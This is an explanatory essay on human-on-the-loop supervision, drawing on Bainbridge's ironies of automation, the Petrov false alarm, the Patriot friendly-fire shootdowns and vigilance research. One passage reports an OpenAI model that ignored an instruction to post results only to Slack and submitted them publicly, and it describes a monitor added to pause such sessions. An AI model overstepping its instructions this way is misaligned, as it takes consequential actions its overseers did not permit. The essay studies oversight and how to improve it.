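# Human-on-the-Loop Supervision and the Moments That Need Human Judgment

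## What human-on-the-loop supervision asks of a person

In human-on-the-loop supervision, a machine acts without waiting for permission while a person monitors it and can interrupt or override it. Control-room operators in process plants and pilots flying on autopilot have worked roughly this way for decades. Researchers now discuss the same arrangement for fleets of driverless vehicles and for AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out a series of steps towards a goal by themselves.

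Human-on-the-loop supervision is attractive because one person can oversee much more work than they could do by hand, and human judgment stays available for the cases the machine gets wrong. Such cases may come once a shift or once a year. The arrangement protects people only if a supervisor who rarely steps in can still notice the problem, understand it and correct it before it causes harm. EU lawmakers rely on something similar in the AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems.

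### In, on and out of the loop

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the term "human in the loop" to aviation, where the person must prevent unintended harm, to autonomous weapons, where the person authorises consequential actions, and to machine learning, where people's responses help train the model. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), written with a Harvard Law School clinic, sets out three categories of weapon. An in-the-loop weapon selects targets and delivers force only on a human command. An on-the-loop weapon selects targets and delivers force under the oversight of an operator who can override it, and an out-of-the-loop weapon does both with no human input.

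The same division exists in a car with driver-assistance software. Suppose the car comes up behind a slow lorry on a motorway, and the software selects a lane change.

- With the driver in the loop, the car signals the proposed change and stays where it is until the driver presses a button.
- With the driver on the loop, the car signals the change and makes it a few seconds later unless the driver cancels.
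- With the driver out of the loop, the car changes lane and the driver has no means of stopping it.

Inattention is far more dangerous on the loop than in it. Suppose the driver is looking at a phone. In the loop, the car stays behind the lorry and the driver loses some time. On the loop, the car pulls out, and nobody prevents a collision if the software has failed to detect a motorcycle in the next lane.

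In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) define a person as in the loop of a decision process if the process cannot produce a decision without that person's contribution. A person is on the loop if the process produces decisions by default, but the person can prevent, modify or override them. They compare the in-the-loop person to a gate and the on-the-loop person to a switch. An older scale of automation levels places the two arrangements next to each other. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6, it gives the human a limited time to veto it. Baum and Laux argue that the person's causal role changes in kind between these levels, although the scale records only one more degree of automation.

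The label applies to individual functions, not to a whole machine. In Baum and Laux's example, a driver is in the loop for lane changes, which the driver confirms, and on the loop for the route, which the driver can override. The same car brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could correct it, so the driver might adjust the brake's sensitivity beforehand but has no role when it acts. Human Rights Watch similarly counted weapons with a human on the loop as fully autonomous if the supervision was so limited that they were effectively out-of-the-loop weapons. A formal power to override can be useless in practice. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, observes that finding a place for people in or on the loop is reassuring, which is a reason to check what the person in that place can do.

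Human-on-the-loop supervision here means supervision in real time. Baum and Laux also use "on the loop" for people who review a system's logs once a day or once a week, and *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) predicts that delayed oversight will become more common because it scales better to autonomous systems. Delayed review can improve later decisions, but it cannot catch a critical event, which means stopping or correcting it before the harm occurs. An event is critical if it leads to serious harm unless someone intervenes within a limited time.

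Many organisations seem to be moving towards human-on-the-loop supervision. In the interviews behind *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), participants agreed almost unanimously that the human in the loop is the current default, and many expected a move to the human on the loop. One participant, speaking about the energy industry, wanted to start with people in the loop and release them step by step as confidence in the system grew. With AI agents, a person can either approve every consequential action or, as *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) describes, monitor through alerts or a dashboard and intervene only on exceptions.

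### Supervisory control

Engineers called this kind of job supervisory control long before AI agents existed. The supervisor sets goals for an automated system, monitors it and intervenes when needed, instead of operating it by hand. Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, describes a person who uses a computer to help interpret what is happening and gives subgoals to a computer, which pursues them automatically.

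His diagrams contain two loops. In the inner loop, a computer close to the task reads sensors and moves the controls at its own speed. In the outer loop, the person reads displays and issues commands through another computer. Distance, delay or limited bandwidth usually separates the two computers, so the supervisor knows the process mostly through what reaches the display.

Sheridan gives the supervisor six functions: planning, teaching the computer what to do, monitoring its work, discovering when it has failed or finished, intervening, and learning from experience. Intervening depends on the other functions. A supervisor who planned the task and gave the commands has some idea of what the computer should be doing at a given moment, while someone who only monitors and intervenes has to get that idea from elsewhere.

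*Forty-five years of man-machine systems* (Sheridan, 2020) compares the supervisor's job to managing a human subordinate. It describes a progression from direct manual control to one person supervising several automated processes at once. The comparison is helpful but limited, because a machine may carry on with the wrong task where a good subordinate would know to ask for help. The essay also suggests that deciding what is good may be the last role left to people.

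Current writers still use the older term for the newer arrangement: *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) characterises on-the-loop approaches as supervisory control. *Humanwashing* (2026) points out that "on the loop" implies that the person will not normally need to act. Writers differ more over what should prompt an intervention. In *Architecting Human-AI Cocreation for Technical Services* (2025), supervisors intervene on their own judgment, never at the system's request. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a seminar report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues (2025), describes a remote supervisor of a vehicle fleet who does not watch continuously. The vehicles pass critical situations to the supervisor, who must drop other work to deal with them, but make the most time-critical decisions themselves. A supervisor may thus learn of a problem by looking or from an alert, and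 most real jobs probably involve both.

### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), is the classic account of what can go wrong in this job. It begins with a designer who considers the human operator unreliable and inefficient and tries to eliminate the role. The designer can automate only the tasks they know how to automate, so the operator is left with the rest, often an arbitrary collection with little support. The operator must also monitor the automatic system and, when it isn't working properly, take over or call someone more experienced.

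Taking over requires practised skill. Bainbridge cites studies of process operators changing a plant's output level. Experienced operators reached the new level smoothly with few actions, while inexperienced operators made the output swing back and forth around the target. Physical skills of this sort deteriorate without use, so an expert who has spent a long period monitoring may perform like a novice. A plant that needs a manual takeover probably has something wrong with it, so the operator needs to be more skilled and less busy than usual.

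Knowledge also fades without use. People retrieve most easily what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the results. Bainbridge reports a concern that the automated systems of the early 1980s relied on supervisors who had once been manual operators, and that later generations would not have their skills. Supervisors also lack a current sense of what the process is doing. Manual operators might come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before taking over to learn this. A supervisor who has to act quickly has no time to do so and must decide on minimal information.

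Monitoring is harder than it looks. Citing earlier experiments on vigilance, Bainbridge writes that even highly motivated people cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. She concludes that an automatic alarm must do the watching, and then asks who will notice when the alarm fails. Making the operator keep a log helps little, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. A more fundamental problem arises if designers installed a computer because it weighs more factors, faster and more precisely than a person. The person then cannot check its decisions in real time and can judge only whether they seem acceptable. This objection is weaker where the machine is merely faster or cheaper and a competent person could still recognise a bad decision.

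*Ironies of Automation* makes an argument and reports no new experiment. It draws on studies by others, mostly of process plants and aircraft cockpits, and on cases its author knew of, such as a plant whose operators switched to manual control at night unless managers were present. It also treats exceeding the half-hour limit as impossible, which is a stronger claim than saying that performance declines.

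Bainbridge did not conclude that people should leave the control room. In her view, people can be impressive problem solvers when they have time, but are less effective under time pressure. Operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of practice thinking about the process as part of their normal work. Operators get less of this practice when the automation works well, so the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training, which Bainbridge calls perhaps the final irony. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) adds that designers tend to treat the variability of human performance as a liability, yet few of their usual solutions would work without it, which is another reason to keep the person.

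### The sceptical argument

These observations support a general case against relying on a person who rarely steps in. In numbered steps it runs as follows.

1. Reliable automation makes critical events rare.
2. People watch poorly for rare events.
3. People who do notice a critical event lack the context to judge it, because the machine has been doing the work.
4. Time runs out while they build up that context.
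5. Alerts do not fill the gap.
6. Therefore occasional intervention fails.

Bainbridge already covered much of this, though she had mixed views on alerts. She thought they were indispensable wherever someone must notice an improbable event quickly, but warned that too many flashing red lights would confuse the operator.

The premises describe tendencies, but the conclusion is categorical. If supervisors notice some rare events and deal properly with most of those, supervision still prevents some harm. Whether it prevents enough depends on how bad the harm is and what other safeguards exist. The time available also ranges from a few seconds for the driver in the lane-change example to perhaps an afternoon for someone supervising a batch of payments. The premises interact too, because a good alert would make poor watching matter much less. The sections below test each premise against experiments,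 accidents and the supervision of AI agents in 2026.

Casual discussion tends to merge several kinds of poor watching. Vigilance decrement means that people get worse at detecting rare signals the longer they watch. Automation complacency means that they check a system too seldom because it has been reliable. Automation bias means that they accept the machine's advice or verdict even though other evidence in front of them contradicts it.

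### The chain from event to catch

A simple formula keeps these failures apart. To catch a critical event, the supervisor must notice it, understand it and act correctly in time, so the probability of a catch is a product:

P(catch) = P(notice) × P(understand, given notice) × P(act correctly in time, given understanding)

Each factor applies only to the events that passed the previous step. The formula fits reasonably well with the four conditions that Langer and colleagues set for effective oversight: epistemic access (being able to know what is going on), causal power over the system, self-control and fitting intentions. Epistemic access matters for noticing and understanding, and causal power for acting. Self-control and intentions matter at every step, since a supervisor who does not care whether the system fails may neither look nor act.

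Invented figures show how the multiplication works. Suppose an alert brings 80% of critical events to the supervisor's attention, and the supervisor would notice 20% without it, independently of the alert. Both miss 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% of events, so the supervisor notices 84%. If the supervisor understands 80% of the events they notice, and acts correctly in time on 80% of those they understand, they handle 0.84 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 54%, of critical events. Nearly half end in harm, even though each step succeeds at least 80% of the time.

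The same figures roughly indicate which improvements would help. A perfect alert would raise the catch rate from 54% to 64%. Keeping the original alert but improving understanding from 80% to 95% would raise it to about the same level. The supervisor's unaided watching adds little in this example, because the alert alone would give a catch rate of 51%. Other figures would rank the improvements differently, but a weak step always limits the catch rate, however good the other steps are.

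The assumption of independence is optimistic. It means that the supervisor notices 20% of the events the alert misses, just as they notice 20% of all events. In practice the alert and the supervisor often depend on the same sensors, so both will miss a fault that leaves the readings normal. Bainbridge describes how automatic control compensates for a developing fault and so hides the trend until it is beyond control. Baum and Laux distinguish between people who form their judgment separately from the machine and people whose judgment depends partly on the machine's representations. A person's value as an independent check often depends on this difference. A dependable alert may also lead the supervisor to look less often and so notice fewer than 20% of events.

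If the supervisor notices only events that the alert also flags, the share of events noticed falls to 80% and the catch rate to 51%. Conversely, a supervisor with a separate source of information, such as a direct view of the road, might be especially good at spotting what the alert misses. If their 20% consisted entirely of events the alert missed, they would notice every event. A supervisor who sees only the screen that displays the alerts is unlikely to come close.

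## Which events require human judgment

The figures above combine all critical events, but the kind of event affects whether an alert can flag it and whether a supervisor can recognise it. There are four kinds to distinguish, and all of them can arise when an AI agent pays a company's invoices while an accountant watches.

- A foreseeable fault is one that a rule can describe in advance. For example, the agent pays the same invoice twice.
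- An out-of-design situation is one that the designers did not consider. A country removes three zeros from its currency, and the agent pays an old invoice at face value in the new money.
- An authorisation question arises when the facts are clear but permission is not, often because people must weigh competing values. A struggling supplier asks for payment a month early, and nobody has told the agent whether it may agree.
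- A harmful sequence consists of steps that each look acceptable, although the whole does not. The agent makes forty payments to a new supplier, each below the limit for approval, and together they use up the year's budget.

### What a machine can flag and a person can recognise

Machines are good at finding foreseeable faults. A rule that compares each invoice with earlier ones will find duplicates more reliably than an accountant scanning a long list. Human judgment matters mainly when someone decides which rules to write and when a rule turns out to be missing.

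Out-of-design situations are much harder to flag, because nobody writes a rule for a situation they have not thought of. Software can sometimes detect unusual inputs, but the invoice in the example looks ordinary, and so does the accountant's screen. The accountant will notice the problem only if they have heard about the currency reform. In *The limits of AI*, Bhardwaj (2025) argues that people can learn from sparse evidence, notice analogies and sense when rules break down, whereas AI relies on patterns in its training data. This contrast may be overstated for current AI systems. Even if it holds, people need the right information to use these abilities, and a display built on the machine's assumptions may not contain it.

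OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a real authorisation question. During an internal evaluation, a model designed to work by itself for very long periods found a better way to train a small language model for a public benchmark. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the benchmark's instructions were to submit results on a public website, and the model followed those. A machine could flag the conflict between the two instructions. A person who saw both would probably recognise the problem at once, but would have to see them before the results were published. OpenAI withdrew the submission quickly but too late, because other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own submissions.

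Earlier OpenAI models stopped and returned to the user when they met a constraint. This brought a person in at roughly the right moment, although nobody had designed it as an alert. The newer model often kept trying, so users could no longer count on it to stop.

A harmful sequence of actions is hard to recognise on a display that shows one action at a time. OpenAI found that steps that each looked acceptable could together lead to an outcome nobody would have approved. It therefore added a monitor that reviews everything the model has done so far and can pause the session and alert the user. The user then examines the work and decides whether it should continue. The pause moves the user from on the loop to in the loop, since nothing more happens until they decide. OpenAI also made long sessions easier to inspect. Showing people a plan instead of single commands might help too, a question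 discussed below under the supervision of agents.

OpenAI tested the monitor and its other new safeguards by replaying a small set of tasks on which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. This is encouraging, but OpenAI was assessing its own system and published no catch rate. It also did not report how often users made the right decision after a pause, which is the step that depends on human judgment.

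### Petrov and the Soviet warning of 1983

The best-known example of a person overruling a machine in an out-of-design situation comes from the Cold War. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command at Serpukhov-15, a bunker near Moscow where Soviet officers monitored early-warning satellites. The system reported that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. A satellite had registered sunlight reflected off high clouds as launches. According to the South China Morning Post's *No Hollywood ending for the man who saved the world*, more than 30 computer checks confirmed the attack. If those checks all used the same satellite data, they would have repeated the error.

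Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false. In The Washington Post's *'I Had A Funny Feeling In My Gut'* (1999), he explained that he had often heard that a nuclear attack would be massive, and that five missiles could do little damage. Soviet ground radar, which a different command centre controlled, showed no sign of an attack. He had worked on the satellite system since its beginnings in the 1970s and knew that it was flawed and had been rushed into service. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, adds that he checked for visual confirmation of the launch. But according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *A posthumous honor for the man who saved the world* (2018), the rules would have led him to report an incoming attack, because the satellite seemed to be operating properly.

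According to The Washington Post, Petrov spent the first 15 seconds of the alert in shock and made his decision less than five minutes after it began. The radar evidence was still weak then, because ground radar cannot see beyond the horizon and would have detected real missiles only some minutes after the satellites did. So Petrov was only modestly confident. In the Los Angeles Times' *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015), an Associated Press interview, he said he had considered the radar more reliable than the satellites.

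It is less clear that he prevented a war. The reports came so quickly that the system had already alerted the general staff automatically, and Petrov could only advise that the alert was false. Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Russian general, told the Associated Press that Soviet leaders would have waited for radar confirmation anyway. Podvig similarly describes a procedure in which leaders could issue a preliminary command that made it possible to transmit a launch order, but the general staff would then wait for positive confirmation, typically nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. He cautions that the Soviet record is fragmentary and comes largely from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. If Dvorkin is right, the false alarm was not strictly a critical event, because the harm would not have followed even if Petrov had confirmed the attack. Petrov still correctly judged the warning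 to be false, with little time and incomplete evidence.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews of the US Army's Patriot air-defence system twice acted on false classifications of friendly aircraft. On 22 March, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. Another Patriot unit later shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

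The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF inquiry into the first shootdown. Patriot classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. Its computer used very broad criteria, covering many such missiles from around the world, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The aircraft also failed to answer the electronic query that identifies friendly aircraft. The inquiry found that the most likely explanation was a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. This fault was foreseeable, and the RAF commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended a cockpit warning for every way the identification equipment could fail.

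According to the inquiry, the crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than ten seconds, while The Cove, an Australian Army website, gives three minutes from the classification to the aircraft's destruction. These figures may refer to different intervals. The inquiry also found that if the crew had delayed firing, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The crew could therefore have saved the aircraft without identifying it.

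In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) describes how the second shootdown happened despite a new precaution. Patriot fires only with an operator's authorisation in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts it. After the loss of the Tornado, units kept the automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, apparently because commanders wanted a second look before anything fired. Radar interference then created a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director, an officer at battalion level, ordered the launchers back to ready, meaning only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the nonexistent missile and instead found and shot down the F/A-18.

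The British inquiry listed training as one of the contributory factors. The US Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and taught them to recognise generic threats rather than false alarms or the specific threats from Iraq. Hawley, who studied the incidents for the Army Research Laboratory, cites a similar criticism from a US Army board, that training consisted of "rote drills" at the expense of high-level judgment. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports that, according to an Army briefing, officers who had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years had lost some of the skills needed to track aircraft.

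Testers had known for years that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft. In Hawley's account, this information never reached operator training. Developers assumed that operators would compensate for the errors, but nobody tested whether they could. Operators in that position provide little independent check on the system, even though they appear to provide one.

Investigators disagreed about how much to blame individuals. US Central Command found no negligence in the Tornado case and concluded that the crew had fired in perceived self-defence under existing rules, according to the American Forces Press Service (2004). After the F/A-18 was lost, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because it found that he had enough evidence to stop the engagement after launch. Hawley calls this hindsight bias. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say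 over AI* cites Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a complex automated system malfunctions. The tactical director seems a fair example.

### Why the outcomes differed

Petrov had several minutes to decide, while the British inquiry estimated that the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about one. He also had information from a different sensor. The Patriot battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached battalion headquarters through a neighbouring unit's radio and lacked a full picture of the surrounding airspace. According to the Ministry of Defence summary, a better picture would have made the crew more likely to identify the Tornado as friendly.

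Petrov and the Patriot crews also had different expectations. Petrov had learned to doubt the satellites, and five missiles did not fit his definite idea of what a real attack would look like. The Patriot crews had learned to trust the classification on the screen, although they could in principle have doubted it because missiles were so rare compared with friendly flights. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, counted nine engagements of ballistic missiles during the campaign amid some 41,000 coalition flights, or more than 4,000 flights for each engagement.

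Waiting also seemed more dangerous for the Patriot crew than for Petrov, because they believed a missile was coming straight at them, which makes their decision easier to understand. If Petrov had wrongly dismissed a real attack, the Soviet leadership would have lost some minutes before radar could correct him. Patriot's automation also had a sound purpose. The Defense Science Board judged the system's defence against ballistic missiles a substantial success, but recommended more operator control because the largely automatic approach suited heavy missile attacks better than crowded skies.

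Independent evidence is not always enough for supervisors to dismiss a false alarm promptly. On 3 June 1980, displays at US Strategic Air Command showed two incoming Soviet missiles and then 200, because a 47-cent computer chip had failed. Officers could also see data directly from satellites and radars, which showed no attack. Even so, Strategic Air Command ordered bomber crews to start their engines about two minutes after the first false reading, and the command centres took more than half an hour to end the alert. When the error returned three days later, bomber crews started their engines again. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) suggests that the operators' checklists gave them no option to distrust the display, and concludes that having a human in the loop guarantees nothing. That may understate what the operators did, since starting the engines was reversible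 and the command centres eventually rejected the warning. Still, the incident suggests that supervisors need permission to act on doubt as well as grounds for it.

### Luck and selective memory

Critics could cite Petrov's own words to argue that he was lucky, and a correct guess proves little about human judgment. He put his confidence at 50/50, and in a 2004 interview he said he had been "in the right place at the right moment", according to Russia Matters, a website on Russian affairs.

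Petrov's reasons can be assessed separately from the outcome. Suppose, using invented figures, that a real attack would produce only five reported launches in the first few minutes 5% of the time and a malfunction would do so 50% of the time. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely should then consider a false alarm ten times as likely as an attack. A massive attack might also begin with a few detections, so the argument became stronger as the minutes passed without more. Petrov did not do this calculation, but his main reason supported the right conclusion before anyone knew what had happened.

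Selective memory is a more serious problem. In 1979 and 1980, US command centres held 1,500 to 2,000 conference calls a year to assess signals of possible missile launches, fewer than 100 of which concerned possible threats to North America. Hardly anyone remembers the officers who correctly dismissed these signals. The command centres also received two or three false computer messages a year, which they did not record before June 1980. A Patriot crew that held its fire on a misclassified aircraft would have left little record of the decision, while the two shootdowns led to several inquiries.

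Unneeded interventions are also easy to forget, because stopping a machine that was working properly usually causes only a delay, which goes unreported. Famous incidents therefore overrepresent disasters and dramatic rescues compared with routine decisions, both good and bad, and it is hard to tell whether they make supervisors look better or worse than they are. Petrov's case shows that a person can recognise a situation outside the machine's design when the machine has missed it. Estimating how often people do so requires counts of all warnings and decisions, which can come from experiments but not from famous incidents.

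### Whether better machines leave less to judge

Better machines may need less human judgment than these old ones, because once a situation outside the design has occurred, people can often treat it as a foreseeable fault. Soviet programmers rewrote the software that should have filtered out the reflections, and the US military changed the format of the message that the faulty chip had corrupted. OpenAI built new tests from the failures it had observed and trained its model to remember instructions better over long tasks.

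New situations keep arising, though, partly because better machines do more. OpenAI's model failed in new ways because it was more persistent, and that persistence also made it useful. Similarly, Hawley recounts that the Army's original guidance was not to use Patriot's automatic mode, but that the Army came to rely on it after upgrades allowed Patriot to engage ballistic missiles and the system seemed to succeed in the 1991 Gulf War. Greater accuracy will not remove authorisation questions either. A better machine may recognise sooner that it lacks permission, but someone still has to grant or refuse it.

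The events that remain are by definition the ones the machine handles badly, though they aren't necessarily difficult for a person. Petrov's reasoning about the five missiles was simple, and the accountant in the currency example only has to follow the news. But supervisors get less practice as events become rarer, and the problems that good engineering doesn't solve may be hard for anyone to understand.

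Improving the machine can reduce harm even if the remaining events are harder. Suppose 100 equally serious critical events occur in a year, of which 80 are foreseeable faults. The supervisor catches 90% of the faults and 40% of the other events, so 8 faults and 12 other events end in harm. If a better machine eliminates the faults, the supervisor's overall catch rate falls from 80% to 40%, but the number of harmful events falls from 20 to 12. Even if the supervisor lost so much practice that they missed every remaining event, the number would only return to 20. The benefit disappears more easily if the organisation responds by giving the machine more work. With three times as much work, there would be 60 difficult events a year, and a supervisor who still caught 40% of them would miss 36.

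## Vigilance: why people miss rare events while watching

A supervisor has to notice an event before judging it. Psychologists have studied this step since the Second World War, when British airborne radar observers were missing German submarines. According to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, the observers flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, watching their screens for small blips. They were well trained and had good reason to try hard, yet they missed more blips the longer they watched.

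### Mackworth's clock test

The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. In his clock test, published in 1948, people watched a hand move in small equal steps around a blank clock face for two hours. They had to report its occasional larger jumps. Their detection accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and then more gradually, a decline known as the vigilance decrement.

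Other laboratories found similar declines. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, compares results from three laboratories where signals came about 30 times an hour. Detection fell from about 85% to 75% in one, and from roughly 70% to just over 50% in the other two.

According to the National Academies, detection declines over the first 20 to 35 minutes of a watch, with at least half of the loss in the first 15. *Predicting Human Performance III*, an earlier review of experiments with simple visual signals, also describes a rapid loss, though a small one. People therefore still detect many signals after Bainbridge's half-hour limit, but fewer than at the start.

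Mackworth also found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decrement. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, which suggests that telling supervisors to stay alert may not work.

A signal every two minutes is rare by laboratory standards, but a supervisor of reliable automation may wait months for a critical event. The clock test shows how time on watch affects detection. Rarity has a separate effect, which may well be larger.

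### Signal detection theory

Signal detection theory explains why rarity matters even to someone who is fully alert. Consider again the accountant who watches an AI agent pay invoices. Each payment gives the accountant some impression of how suspicious it is. Wrong payments look more suspicious on average than proper ones, but the two groups overlap, because some proper payments look odd and some wrong ones look ordinary. The accountant has to choose a level of suspicion above which to object. This level is called the criterion. There are four possible outcomes:

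- a hit, when the accountant objects to a wrong payment
- a miss, when the accountant lets a wrong payment through
- a false alarm, when the accountant objects to a proper payment
- a correct rejection, when the accountant lets a proper payment through.

The accountant's sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the difference between the average suspicion that each of the two groups arouses, measured in standard deviations. A larger d′ means less overlap between the groups. It also means an easier task, as MITRE, a US research organisation, notes in a review of vigilance research. Sensitivity depends on the observer's skill and the information available, while the criterion depends on what the observer expects and the consequences of each kind of error.

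The hit rate alone cannot separate the ability to detect a problem from the willingness to report one. An accountant who objects to every payment has a 100% hit rate without being able to tell good payments from bad. Researchers therefore also count false alarms. They convert both rates into standard deviations from the middle of a normal curve, then subtract the false-alarm value from the hit value to get d′, a measure of the ability to detect. With 84% hits (+1) and 16% false alarms (−1), d′ is 2.

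### A worked example

The best criterion is the one that keeps the total cost of errors lowest. If suspicion follows a normal curve with the same spread in both groups, and correct decisions cost nothing, the best criterion is

k = d′/2 + (1/d′) × ln[((1 − p)/p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)]

Here k is the distance above the average suspicion for a proper payment, and p is the base rate, the share of cases that are critical events. The table gives results for an accountant whose d′ is always 2.

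| Base rate | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Best criterion | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1.0 | 84% | 16% |
| 1% | 1 | 3.3 | 10% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 99 | 1.0 | 84% | 16% |

When half of all payments are wrong, the accountant should object to any payment that looks more like a typical wrong one than a typical proper one, and catches 84% of the wrong ones. When only 1% are wrong, most odd-looking payments are proper. The accountant should then object only in extreme cases, and catches about 10% of the wrong payments, despite being just as able to tell them from proper ones.

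If 100 of 10,000 payments are wrong, the stricter accountant misses about 90 of them and raises about 5 false alarms, making about 95 errors. Someone who never looked at the payments would make 100. If misses and false alarms are equally bad, watching is hardly worth the effort.

For critical events, misses are worse than false alarms. If a miss is 99 times as bad, this exactly offsets the rarity of wrong payments, and the best criterion returns to 1. The accountant again catches 84 of the 100 wrong payments, but also objects to about 1,570 proper ones, or 19 for every wrong payment caught. If each objection takes a minute to settle, settling all of them, right and wrong, takes about 28 hours. The total harm from errors is still roughly a third of what it would be under the strict criterion.

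Better information would reduce misses with far fewer false alarms. If misses and false alarms are equally bad and 1% of payments are wrong, an accountant with a d′ of 4.2 instead of 2 would also catch 84% of the wrong payments, but would raise only about 7 false alarms in 10,000 payments.

Nobody does this calculation while watching a screen, and people may weigh errors differently from their employers. A false alarm annoys colleagues the same day, but a supervisor may not learn of a miss for years. Some experiments suggest that people respond to the stakes. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that rewarding some targets more than others reduced the effect of rarity, although rarity still had more influence than reward.

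### What declines during a watch

A falling hit rate could mean that observers see less well or that they have become less willing to report. In 1963, two teams applied signal detection theory to this question. Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that observers adopted a stricter criterion for reporting, while Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor found that observers lost sensitivity. *The vigilance decrement* recounts that John Swets, who helped develop the theory, reviewed the evidence in 1977. He concluded that observers consistently became stricter as a watch went on, and that their sensitivity fell less often, by around 20% when it did.

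Raja Parasuraman then identified conditions under which sensitivity falls. In an experiment he published in 1979, people heard 15 or 30 sounds a minute. Some listened for a tone hidden in a burst of noise and could judge each sound on its own. Others listened for a tone slightly louder than usual, so they had to remember the usual loudness. Hits and false alarms fell in all four groups, which suggests that everyone became less willing to report a signal. Sensitivity fell only in the group that had to compare loudness at the faster rate.

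See and colleagues (1995) tested this pattern in a meta-analysis of 42 studies published between 1980 and 1992, covering 138 experimental conditions. For each condition, they divided the drop in sensitivity from the first to the last part of the watch by a measure of the variability in the scores. The average was 0.73, and sensitivity fell in the great majority of conditions, so the loss was much more widespread than Swets had thought.

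The size of the loss depended on the task. Where people compared a physical signal with a remembered standard, as in Parasuraman's loudness task, See and colleagues' model predicted almost no loss at the slowest rate of events and a loss of about 1.0 at the fastest. In tasks with letters or digits that needed no remembered standard, the predicted loss also grew with the rate of events, but only to about 0.5. In the other two types of task, faster events slightly reduced the predicted loss. A supervisor watching a fast stream of readings for small changes is therefore at particular risk of seeing less well. When events come slowly in the first two types of task, the main loss is probably in the observer's willingness to report.

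Thomson and colleagues (2016) questioned whether sensitivity falls at all in many modern experiments. People in short, easy tasks make almost no false alarms, so if they become stricter about what counts as a target, only their hit rate can fall noticeably, and the calculation wrongly shows a loss of sensitivity. To test this, they asked people to pick out words for four-legged animals and gave one group some animals without four legs as tempting wrong answers. When they compared only the targets with these tempting words, people had become stricter but no less sensitive. Fraulini and colleagues (2017) replied that the argument had theoretical and methodological problems, and *The vigilance decrement* agrees that it ignores much of the earlier research.

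A third possibility is that observers sometimes stop paying attention altogether. McCarley and Yamani (2021) measured how detection varied with the strength of the signal. They found that over time sensitivity fell, the criterion became stricter, and lapses, in which people failed to respond however strong the signal was, became more common. When other researchers applied the same method to a large existing data set, lapses accounted for the apparent loss of sensitivity. At a conference in May 2026, Skinner, Cook and colleagues presented *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, which attributed the decline in the task they studied to changes in the criterion.

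Lapses are the most worrying of the three for supervision because a supervisor will miss even a glaring problem during a lapse, while one with a strict criterion will still report it.

### Rare targets that stay in view

The signals in most vigilance experiments are brief, but *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a screening image remains until the expert moves on. Being able to look for longer might help people detect targets, although the targets are very rare. In North America, breast screening finds about three or four cancers for every 1,000 women.

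In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) tested how rarity affects such searches. People looked for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs of objects. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. This rise in misses is called the low-prevalence effect, where "prevalence" means base rate.

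When targets are rare, people's behaviour changes roughly as signal detection theory predicts. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* summarises studies in which rarity lowered both hits and false alarms. People also looked at fewer objects and decided more quickly that no target was there.

Detection falls further for extremely rare targets. Researchers analysed millions of searches from Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players look for illegal items in luggage. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the items that appeared in more than 1% of searches, but only 27% of those that appeared in less than 0.15%. Thirty of the 78 illegal items were in the rarer group. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, the underlying paper, compares them to a sign of breast cancer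 that appears in fewer than 0.05% of mammograms.

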